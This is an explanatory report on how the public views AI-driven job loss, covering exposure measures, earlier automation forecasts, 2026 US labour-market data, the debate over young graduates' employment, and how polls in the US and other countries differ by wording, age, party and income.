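# Public attitudes to AI-driven job loss, and the debate between techno-optimists and techno-pessimists

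## Forecasts of job loss and what the labour market shows

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work people do at a desk, including drafting documents, writing computer code and answering customers. Whether it will leave many desk workers without jobs has been a public question since November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Techno-optimists hold that technology does much more good than harm, or that people can make it do so, and the accelerationists among them want AI development to go as fast as possible. Techno-pessimists hold that AI under present conditions will do more harm than good, and some of them favour degrowth, a deliberate reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. Judging what both camps and poll respondents say about jobs takes some knowledge of what earlier forecasters predicted and what has happened to employment so far.

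### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper in a small firm enters invoices, matches the ledger against the bank statement, runs the payroll, chases customers who have not paid, and explains to the owner why cash is short. AI software can do the first two with little help, but the last two depend on knowing the customers and having the owner's trust.

Economists define an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could do. The most widely used ratings, first published in 2023, come from a team led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI. Human raters and the model GPT-4 went through the task lists in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 on the team's middle measure if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to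 build extra software around it, and 0 otherwise. If bookkeepers had ten equally important tasks, with four scoring 1, four scoring 0.5 and two scoring 0, their exposure score would be (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6.

Job losses among bookkeepers also depend on how much bookkeeping customers buy, so that 0.6 does not mean that six in ten will lose their jobs. Suppose AI lets each bookkeeper handle twice as many accounts. If demand stays the same, half the bookkeepers are surplus. If lower prices increase demand by half, a quarter are surplus. If demand more than doubles, firms hire more bookkeepers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, make the general point that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay from Free Systems, cites an argument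 by the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that jobs with many different tasks are harder to automate completely, so a simple job with modest exposure might disappear before a complicated one with high exposure.

### Earlier alarms and the 47% figure

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for job loss that occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary and expected a fifteen-hour working week within a century. Over the next few years about a quarter of American workers lost their jobs, mainly because spending collapsed rather than because machines replaced them. The jobs came back with the war economy, even though the machines were still in use.

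The worry returned with the first industrial computers. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics and activists, warned President Lyndon Johnson that automated production would break the link between work and income, and asked for a universal guaranteed income. A national commission that Johnson set up the same year concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work itself. By then unemployment was below 4%. Both episodes count against the idea that machines bring a permanent shortage of work, although workers such as lift operators did lose their jobs. It is less clear how far these episodes apply to AI, because people displaced by earlier inventions could move to tasks that machines could not do, and the dispute over AI is largely about how many such tasks will remain.

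In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, studied which occupations computers could in principle take over. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm on those labels, using nine characteristics of each occupation related to dexterity, creativity and social skill, to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as "high risk", and these made up 47% of US employment. This is the best-known modern forecast of job loss, although Frey and Osborne did not predict how many of those jobs would actually be lost.

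The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that could technically be automated as a whole, over a period Frey and Osborne loosely put at "a decade or two". They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. News reports and conference slides omitted this qualification, and the figure spread worldwide as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would vanish.

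Later researchers kept the 70% threshold but got much lower estimates by looking at workers instead of occupations. In a 2016 OECD paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which employees reported what they did at work, and put 9% of US jobs at high risk. Bookkeeping shows why the estimates differ. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. A 2018 OECD study estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk and another 32% faced substantial change. Eloundou's team later estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and about 19% had at least half. These figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different things and are not competing forecasts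 of unemployment.

### The US labour market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, but the job market was weaker than that rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and hiring stalled, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026), an article in the trade publication HRD America. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 and official statistics generally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People without jobs have trouble finding one, but layoffs are rare. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reported in October that new claims for unemployment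 benefit had stayed below 200,000 for a month, which has seldom happened since the 1960s.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be far too low because it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that never appear and teams that shrink as people leave. It also relies on the reasons companies give, and a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas give some reason to suspect this. Announced cuts blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, to 1,265 in October, a drop that is hard to explain by changes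 in the technology.

Goldman's economists also estimated in June, from their own model, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month on balance. They estimated that construction employment tied to data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, was 319,000 above its normal trend. Lichtenberg pointed out that nobody should subtract one figure from the other, because the construction figure is an estimate of excess growth since 2022 and the work ends when the building is finished.

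Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that, despite the calm, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs projects that AI could displace one worker in eleven, and finds that companies have historically delayed such layoffs until recessions. A month later, the bank expected the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If Briggs is right about the timing, the calm in 2026 is weak evidence of how many jobs will be lost later, and nobody can properly test his forecast until the next downturn.

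Executives give a similar picture. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine managers in ten reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% on average, with about two thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). American managers expected a larger cut of 1.2%. About 3,000 American employees, who unlike the managers do not decide on hiring, were asked the same question and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

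### The dispute over young graduates

If firms adjust by hiring less, people looking for their first job should notice first. Unemployment among recent US graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026). Economists disagree about why it rose.

The strongest evidence pointing to AI comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They find no general displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the first group 19% lower than if it had kept pace with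 the second. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people use it mostly as an aid.

The three economists call these findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT was released, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP records, which over-represent large firms and occupations exposed to AI.

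Remote work is the main rival explanation. Firms may hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train remotely, and Liberty Street Economics' *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a New York Fed analysis, attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work, and that exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall is a new one.

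Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago raised a different objection, telling NPR that if AI were replacing beginners, the firms that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. A study of more than 21,000 US firms found that entry-level headcount rose 12% at the firms that invested most in AI in the two years after they adopted it. This doesn't settle the question, because firms that were already growing may also be the ones with money to spend on AI.

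A more direct test came in the summer of 2026. Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years. It found no spike, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, but this wider rate had not risen significantly from previous years either.

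These results are at least partly compatible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people working in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates without work. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the first count but does not add to the second. AI may well be closing some of the usual ways into a profession without leaving many graduates unemployed, though it is unclear how much of this change is due to AI.

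### What economists expect

Public forecasts range from no effect to upheaval. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

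Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, which the economists gave a 39% probability, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" scenario (47%), it handles almost all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario (14%), AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, outdo every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and direct robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

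Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist forecast an unemployment rate of only 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But the economists expected labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. As in November 2026, people who stop looking for work drop out of the unemployment rate, so anyone who tracks only that rate could miss most of the loss. The economists were far from certain, with an 80% range for participation in 2050 of 45.5% to 61%.

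Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI will improve, so progress in AI alone will not settle the argument. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of that year's progress in AI. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's statement *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns of a possible economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum also signed it, although they disagree about how AI has affected graduates so far.

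### How polls and survey experiments work

If pollsters pick people at random, a few thousand answers resemble those of the whole country. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned 5,062 adults in the autumn of 2026 and found that 48% were very concerned that people who want work cannot find it. Brown and Rothschild give the margin of error as 1.6 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 46.4% and 49.6%. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 98/√*n* percentage points, which is 1.4 here. The poll's margin is slightly larger because pollsters give extra weight to groups that answer less often. The margin covers only the chance involved in selecting the sample, not the effect of the question's wording, which can be much larger. Pew asked about other people's chances of finding work, not about national expectation (a person's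 belief about what AI will do to the number of jobs in the country) or personal job fear (the worry that AI will take one's own job or that of someone in the household).

Researchers use survey experiments to find out what changes people's answers, which a poll alone cannot show. They might give a random half of their respondents a forecast that AI will eliminate millions of jobs, give the other half a text on an unrelated subject, and then ask everyone the same question about their own job. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be alike in age, politics and temperament, apart from sampling error. If 40% of the first group are worried and 30% of the second, the best estimate is that the forecast raised the share who are worried by ten percentage points. That estimate applies only to this text and to answers given minutes after reading it. To learn whether the effect lasts,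 the researchers have to survey the same people again later.

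## Expecting job loss for the country and fearing it for oneself

In the summer of 2026, about seven in ten American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only about a quarter of American workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. Both polls can be right, because people can expect job losses nationally without fearing for their own job, and vice versa. Expecting losses for the country need not involve any anxiety, while fear for one's own job also depends on a person's occupation, savings and plans.

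### Polls about the country

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Respondents were asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Of these adults, 71% expected fewer jobs, 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% answered "not sure".

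The share expecting fewer jobs rose seven points from 64% in August 2024. The Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the newer survey. If the older survey had the same margin, chance alone would seldom produce a change of more than about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2), so the rise is almost certainly real. Few of the people who switched to expecting fewer jobs can have previously expected more, since the share expecting more jobs was 5% in both surveys. The share answering "not much difference" fell by four points, and the share answering "not sure" fell by two.

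Gallup, another polling organisation, runs a similar survey series with Bentley University about the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, compared with 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* adds that 6% expected an increase.

More people expect job losses within ten years than within twenty, more likely because the surveys offered different answer options than because people believe the jobs will come back in the second decade. Gallup's two figures leave only 15% for all other answers, whereas 24% of Pew's respondents were unsure or expected little difference. Among Pew's respondents who gave a definite answer, 71 / (71 + 5 + 10), or 83%, expected fewer jobs, slightly more than Gallup found.

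Neither question measures how many jobs people expect to be lost. Someone who expects employment to fall by 1% gives the same answer as someone who expects half of all jobs to disappear. When pollsters describe something more drastic, fewer people agree. Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about how companies behave, surveyed 1,000 adults in April 2026 for its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026). About 58% expected AI to increase unemployment, but only 30% thought large-scale job losses were the likely outcome over the next two or three years. Another 29% expected fewer entry-level positions. The 71% therefore includes many people who expect losses well short of a collapse.

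### Polls about oneself

Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. This Gallup question is about technology in general, so some of these workers may have been thinking of robots or self-checkout machines rather than AI. The figure also covers only people with jobs, who are roughly 60% of American adults, so the worried workers make up about 16% of all adults. It leaves out graduates who can't find a first job, although the effects of AI seem to appear first in hiring.

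The figure doubles when the question includes the household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults that ended on June 8 and had a margin of error of two percentage points. The poll found that 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37% did not worry about this at all, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer.

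The wider question could raise the number considerably even if nobody had become more afraid. Suppose every worker has a 27% chance of being worried about their own job, independently of the others in the household. In a home with two workers, the chance that at least one is worried is 1 − 0.73², or 47%, which covers most of the gap between 27% and 53%. This is a simplification, because partners tend to share their moods, many homes have one worker or none, and people may worry about a daughter's job when the daughter does not.

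Wording can have a similar effect. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of American adults who use the internet agreed that AI might replace their jobs. That is a much weaker statement than Gallup's, because someone can agree that AI *might* replace their job and give it no further thought.

A survey can also understate workers' worry about losing their jobs if its percentages include people who have no job. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports from a global survey that only 13% of Pakistanis were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing their jobs. But 52% of the respondents did no paid work and nearly 26% gave no answer. Only 10% said they were not worried, so a majority of those who had a job and gave an opinion were worried. The same survey found more unworried than worried people worldwide,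 and the same caution applies there if that figure also includes people without jobs.

### One respondent, four questions

The four American polls differ in whom they ask and what they ask about:

| Poll | Who answers | What the question is about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 (McClain and Park) | 3,488 adults | Number of US jobs over 20 years | 71% expect fewer |
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 (Gallup) | Adults | Number of US jobs over ten years | 79% expect fewer |
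| Gallup, September 2026 (Saad) | Workers | Technology making one's own job obsolete | 27% worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 (Reuters) | 4,531 adults | AI putting oneself or someone in the household out of work | 53% worry |

Denise, a hypothetical 58-year-old dental hygienist in Ohio, responds to all four polls. Her 24-year-old son lives with her and answers customers' messages for an insurance company. She tells Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs, because software is taking over clerical work and it is hard to see what will replace it. She gives the same answer to the Bentley-Gallup question because she thinks most of this will happen within ten years. She tells Gallup she isn't worried about technology's effect on her own job, because no machine on the market cleans teeth and she is seven years from retirement. But she tells Reuters/Ipsos that she is worried for someone in her household,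 meaning her son.

Denise now belongs to the 71%, the 79% and the 53% but not the 27%, and her answers are consistent. If her son moves into his own flat next month, her answer to Reuters/Ipsos will change to "no", even though neither his job nor her opinion of AI has changed. The opposite combination is also consistent. A translator may believe that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, but that none of the new jobs will be in translation.

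### Why more people expect losses than fear them

Part of the gap needs no psychological explanation. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had answered "fewer jobs" would be right, and nine workers in ten would still be employed. Goldman projects that AI would displace one worker in eleven, and 27% of workers, about three times that share, already worry about their own jobs. The 27% is therefore not obviously too low. The workers' worry isn't irrational either, since even a 10% chance of losing one's income is worth worrying about.

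A pollster could find a real inconsistency only by asking the same people what share of jobs will disappear and how likely they are to lose their own. If these people were consistent, and typical of all workers, the two average answers would roughly match. None of the four polls collected either number.

The gap also appears when people make a prediction about themselves instead of reporting a worry. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* reports that in the autumn of 2024, about a third of workers expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for them. Two months earlier, 64% of adults had told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs in the country.

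One possible explanation is that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives. *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026), an article from Ipsos iSay, reports a survey in many countries in which 71% expected their personal future to improve, 49% expected the economy to improve, and 67% expected AI to cause job losses in their country. The 22-point gap between the first two figures has nothing to do with AI, which suggests that some of the gap on jobs would exist for any threat. American employees showed a similar pattern in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. They expected AI to slightly raise employment at their own firms over three years, while managers expected a cut. It is hard for most firms to add jobs while the country loses them, although three years is much shorter than Pew's twenty.

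But this optimism has limits, and many people do not simply assume that bad things happen to others. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves.

Another possible explanation is that workers know their own jobs better than other people's. A bookkeeper knows that half the work is coaxing explanations out of clients, but may picture a paralegal as someone who only reads documents. If this were the main reason, people who understand AI and have tried it on their own work should be less worried than others, as should workers in jobs less exposed to AI.

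The evidence for this explanation is weak. In Pew's international survey, people who had heard more about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Pew also found that lower- and middle-income American workers were more likely than better-paid workers to expect fewer opportunities for themselves, even though Eloundou's team found that exposure to AI tends to be higher in well-paid occupations. The employees who expected growth at their firms knew less about hiring plans than the managers who expected cuts. These findings don't rule the explanation out, because hearing about AI is not the same as using it and low-paid workers have other reasons to feel insecure. A proper test would compare people who use AI at work with people in the same occupation who don't.

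News coverage is a third possible explanation. People have to rely on the media for their picture of the national labour market, but they can check claims about their own job against what happens at work. The Reuters/Ipsos poll followed a series of announced job cuts, including the software firm Intuit's plan to lay off 17% of its staff. The link between awareness and pessimism is also consistent with this explanation.

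However, fear for one's own job has recently risen faster than the expectation of national job losses. Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup's personal figure rose seven points and its national figure six. That means about a third more workers were worried than a year earlier, while the number expecting national losses rose by only a twelfth. This counts against the idea that news coverage mainly affects beliefs about the country, though it is not decisive, because national expectation was already high and had less room to grow. Coverage may have first changed what people expected for the country and may now be changing what they expect for themselves.

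*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August survey of young adults in which more than a quarter said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. A share this large doesn't require mass displacement, because many people can know the same person who lost a job. If everyone knows 100 people and 0.3% of people have lost a job to AI, the chance of knowing at least one of them is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. Small losses can therefore give a large part of the public what feels like first-hand evidence, provided that the people who lost their jobs are right about the cause.

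### Young adults changed their minds most

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. It rose less in older groups: from 66% to 74% among people aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. Young adults had been noticeably more hopeful than the middle-aged in 2024, but by 2026 the two groups were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs.

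Results for a single age group are less precise because they rest on fewer interviews, but Gallup independently found almost the same thing. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, and the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The next largest rise that Gallup reports in the share expecting fewer jobs was among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%. The largest rises were thus among workers near the start of their careers, when they need someone to hire them, and workers far enough along that starting again would be hard.

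Young people may be responding to the weak market for graduates, but their view of AI has worsened in other respects too. In the same Gallup survey, the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park et al., 2026) found that young adults drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education. Someone who has come to dislike a technology may answer every question about it more negatively, including the one about jobs. To separate the effect of the job market from that of a general dislike of AI, researchers would have to follow the same young people as they look for work.

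The timing is not completely clear either. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults with the pollster YouGov in mid-May and found that most younger people expected fewer jobs, but by a somewhat smaller majority than older people. CBS suggested that familiarity with AI might explain the difference. Pew's survey six weeks later found no such gap between people under 30 and those aged 30 to 64. The two polls used different samples and may group ages differently, so they do not show that opinion shifted in those six weeks. But if the age group that knows AI best is also the one whose expectations have worsened most, familiarity cannot be very reassuring.

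Expectation and worry can move in opposite directions, as they did among people aged 50 to 64. In 2024, 56% of them told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2026 that share had fallen to 47%, while the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs had risen slightly, from 69% to 72%. McClain and Park give no reason for this. Perhaps some of these people are close to retirement, or have found AI more useful than they expected.

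### Party, income and occupation

In the United States, Democrats worry somewhat more than Republicans about AI and jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried about jobs in their own household. Education can't explain much of this 14-point gap. Reuters notes that Democrats attract more college graduates, who might feel more threatened by software that does desk work, but the worry was spread fairly evenly across education levels, as well as across age and gender. Attitudes to business or to the government of the day might explain more of the gap. CBS found that people who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI were especially likely to expect job losses, and that Democrats and independents had such doubts more often than Republicans.

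If people judge their own exposure, occupation should matter more than party, and income and education are rough guides to occupation. The survey evidence on these two is mixed. A European Commission survey of 18 member states, carried out in the spring, found that fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). That agrees with Pew's finding about lower- and middle-income workers, but not with the even spread across education levels in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

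A possible reason is that the questions mix the chance that AI can do a job with the harm that losing it would cause. The chance is often higher for an accountant than for a cleaner, but the accountant usually has savings, qualifications and contacts that would reduce the harm. People can reasonably consider both when a pollster asks how worried they are. A low-paid worker with a small chance of displacement may have more to worry about than a well-paid one with a large chance. Fear in an occupation is therefore not a reliable measure of how exposed it is to AI.

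### Experts, employers and students

AI experts are more hopeful than the public, especially about work. *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*, a news report on a 2025 Pew comparison, says that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, while 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned. On jobs, 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

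The experts know the technology better, but they also earn their living from it, and they don't necessarily know how employers will use it. Economists might be better judges of that. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed thought rapid AI progress unlikely but expected many people to leave the labour force if it happened. They may therefore differ from the public less about the direction of the effect than about its size and likelihood, which polls of the public don't measure.

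In Britain, King's College London found a similar gap between employers and everyone else. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* summarises the study, which appeared in June 2026 and covered 2,000 members of the public, 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 500 employers. Among the public, 57% believed AI would lead to widespread unemployment, and 17% believed it would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated. Nearly half of employers believed AI would create as many jobs as it displaced. New job opportunities from AI excited 69% of employers and 28% of the public.

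American executives seem less optimistic. Just Capital found that the share of corporate leaders who expected large-scale job losses within two or three years rose from 13% to 22% between its spring and summer waves, which it describes as a 70% jump. But the summer wave included only 105 leaders, and with samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of about ten points, so the rise may not be real. There is stronger evidence that leaders expect fewer entry-level positions, which 52% of them thought the most likely outcome. Only 29% of the public gave that answer, and about as many expected large-scale losses.

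Students in the King's study were more pessimistic than the public about the country in the long run, but more optimistic about the job market they were about to enter. One in three students thought that AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with one in five of the public. Yet students were more than twice as likely to believe, wrongly, that graduate vacancies had increased since 2022. This contrast is some of the better evidence that people are optimistic about their own prospects.

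Seven in ten British workers also told the King's researchers that they were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. This worry is different from expecting job losses nationally or fearing for one's own job. A nurse with a secure post can worry about what mass unemployment would do to the neighbours, house prices or public services. A poll that reports only "worry about AI and jobs" does not distinguish that nurse from a call-centre worker who expects to be laid off.

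### Differences between countries

Pew asked people in 37 countries how they expected AI to affect the number of jobs. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert and colleagues (2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality, and a mixture of concern and excitement about AI in general. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more in nearly every country. The expectation of fewer jobs was most common in South Korea and Australia, at 76% in both, followed by the United States at 71%.

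The headline "most of the world" is a slight overstatement. Across the 37 countries, the median share expecting fewer jobs was 46%, while 13% expected little difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were not sure. (These are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%.) Expecting job losses is the most common view in most countries, but often not a majority view.

Poorer countries were less pessimistic, and in Nigeria 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% more. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries fear for white-collar jobs, which are more common there. Uncertainty probably explains part of the difference too, since in Thailand and the Philippines more people answered "not sure" than "fewer jobs". Within many middle-income countries, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. As a rough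 check, leaving out the unsure raises the share expecting fewer jobs to 46 / (46 + 13 + 9), or 68%, for the median figures and to 83% for the United States, which narrows the gap between them from 25 points to about 15. Uncertainty does not explain Nigeria's result, since about as many people there expected more jobs as expected fewer.

Fear for one's own job follows a different pattern across countries. S&P Global found that about half of adult internet users in China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two thirds in South Korea and India. South Korea is high on both measures, but India has a far lower average income than the United States and more personal fear. Young Indians agreed especially strongly. Many of India's internet users work in or hope to join an industry that sells software and office services to foreign companies, so they may have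 good reason to feel exposed. They are also younger and more urban than the country's population, so the result should not be applied to Indian farmers.

Differences in AI use do not explain the pattern. S&P Global found that most consumers in the Asia-Pacific countries it surveyed used generative AI, compared with just under half in the United States, but Chinese consumers were no more fearful than Americans.

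Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden between June and October 2024 and received 1,026 completed questionnaires. Respondents had to say whether AI would or would not lead to a major increase in unemployment, and 40.9% said it would. That is a more drastic outcome than Pew's "fewer jobs", and the survey is two years older than Pew's, so the Swedes were not necessarily much less pessimistic than the Americans.

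The Swedish researchers also grouped respondents by their patterns of answers about unemployment, democracy, living standards, medicine and uncontrollable AI. The largest group, 47% of respondents, was broadly optimistic, and 21% of its members expected a major rise in unemployment. The researchers called the second group, 42% of respondents, ambivalent. In this group, 70% expected a major rise in unemployment, but most also expected AI to bring major medical advances. The remaining 11% of respondents were sceptics who expected little of AI, good or bad, and only 8% of them expected mass unemployment. Low concern about jobs can therefore reflect either optimism about AI or doubt that it will have much effect.

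More educated people were more likely to be in the optimistic group. Optimists rated their own knowledge of AI higher than sceptics did, but not clearly higher than the ambivalent group did. So people who felt they understood AI were more likely to expect it to matter, but not much more likely to think jobs were safe.

### Hopes for growth and other priorities

Several polls seem to show that the public is warming to AI. Just Capital found that 70% of Americans expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% in the autumn of 2025. The share who expected it to help economic growth rose from 47% to 59%. But the share who expected it to increase unemployment stayed at about 58% in all three waves. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% (70 + 58 − 100) expected AI both to be good for society and to increase unemployment.

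Expecting job losses is therefore compatible with approving of AI on the whole. Someone might think that better medicine and cheaper goods are worth the disruption, or that the unemployment will be brief. The results of the poll by Axios, a news site, and the research company CivicScience are consistent with this. More than 7,300 adults answered it online between October 1 and 26, 2026. Berkowitz reports that positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

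Berkowitz reads the contrast as one between AI's effects on society as a whole and its effects on individuals. That seems wrong, because the number of jobs, like growth, describes the whole economy. Respondents appear to expect the economy to produce more with fewer workers. This forecast is coherent and resembles what some economists think would follow from rapid progress in AI.

The rising optimism in Just Capital's polling is harder to reconcile with other polls about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wordings and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Wording did change the size of each group, partly because many people choose a middle answer when a question offers one. In Pew's survey, 37% of respondents were equally concerned and excited. Only 9% were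 mainly positive in each of the Pew and Gallup surveys. In Gallup's series, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% between 2025 and 2026, while Just Capital found growing approval over the same period.

Different questions may account for some of the disagreement between the polls. Just Capital asked for a forecast five years ahead in a survey about how companies use AI, and people can dislike what AI does now and still expect it to turn out well. Its latest interviews also took place in April, before the wave of layoffs in May. But these explanations are guesses, and most of the evidence suggests that Americans became less favourable to AI during the year. The polls conflict much less on jobs. Just Capital's figure for unemployment did not improve, although its other figures did.

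Even so, very few Americans name AI when pollsters ask them for the most important problem facing the country. The 71% may still have been sincere. The question usually comes without a list of answers, and people tend to name whatever is pressing at the moment, such as rent and other prices, immigration or the government itself, rather than job losses spread over 20 years. Some people worried about AI may also answer "unemployment" or "the economy", and the pollster then counts them under that heading.

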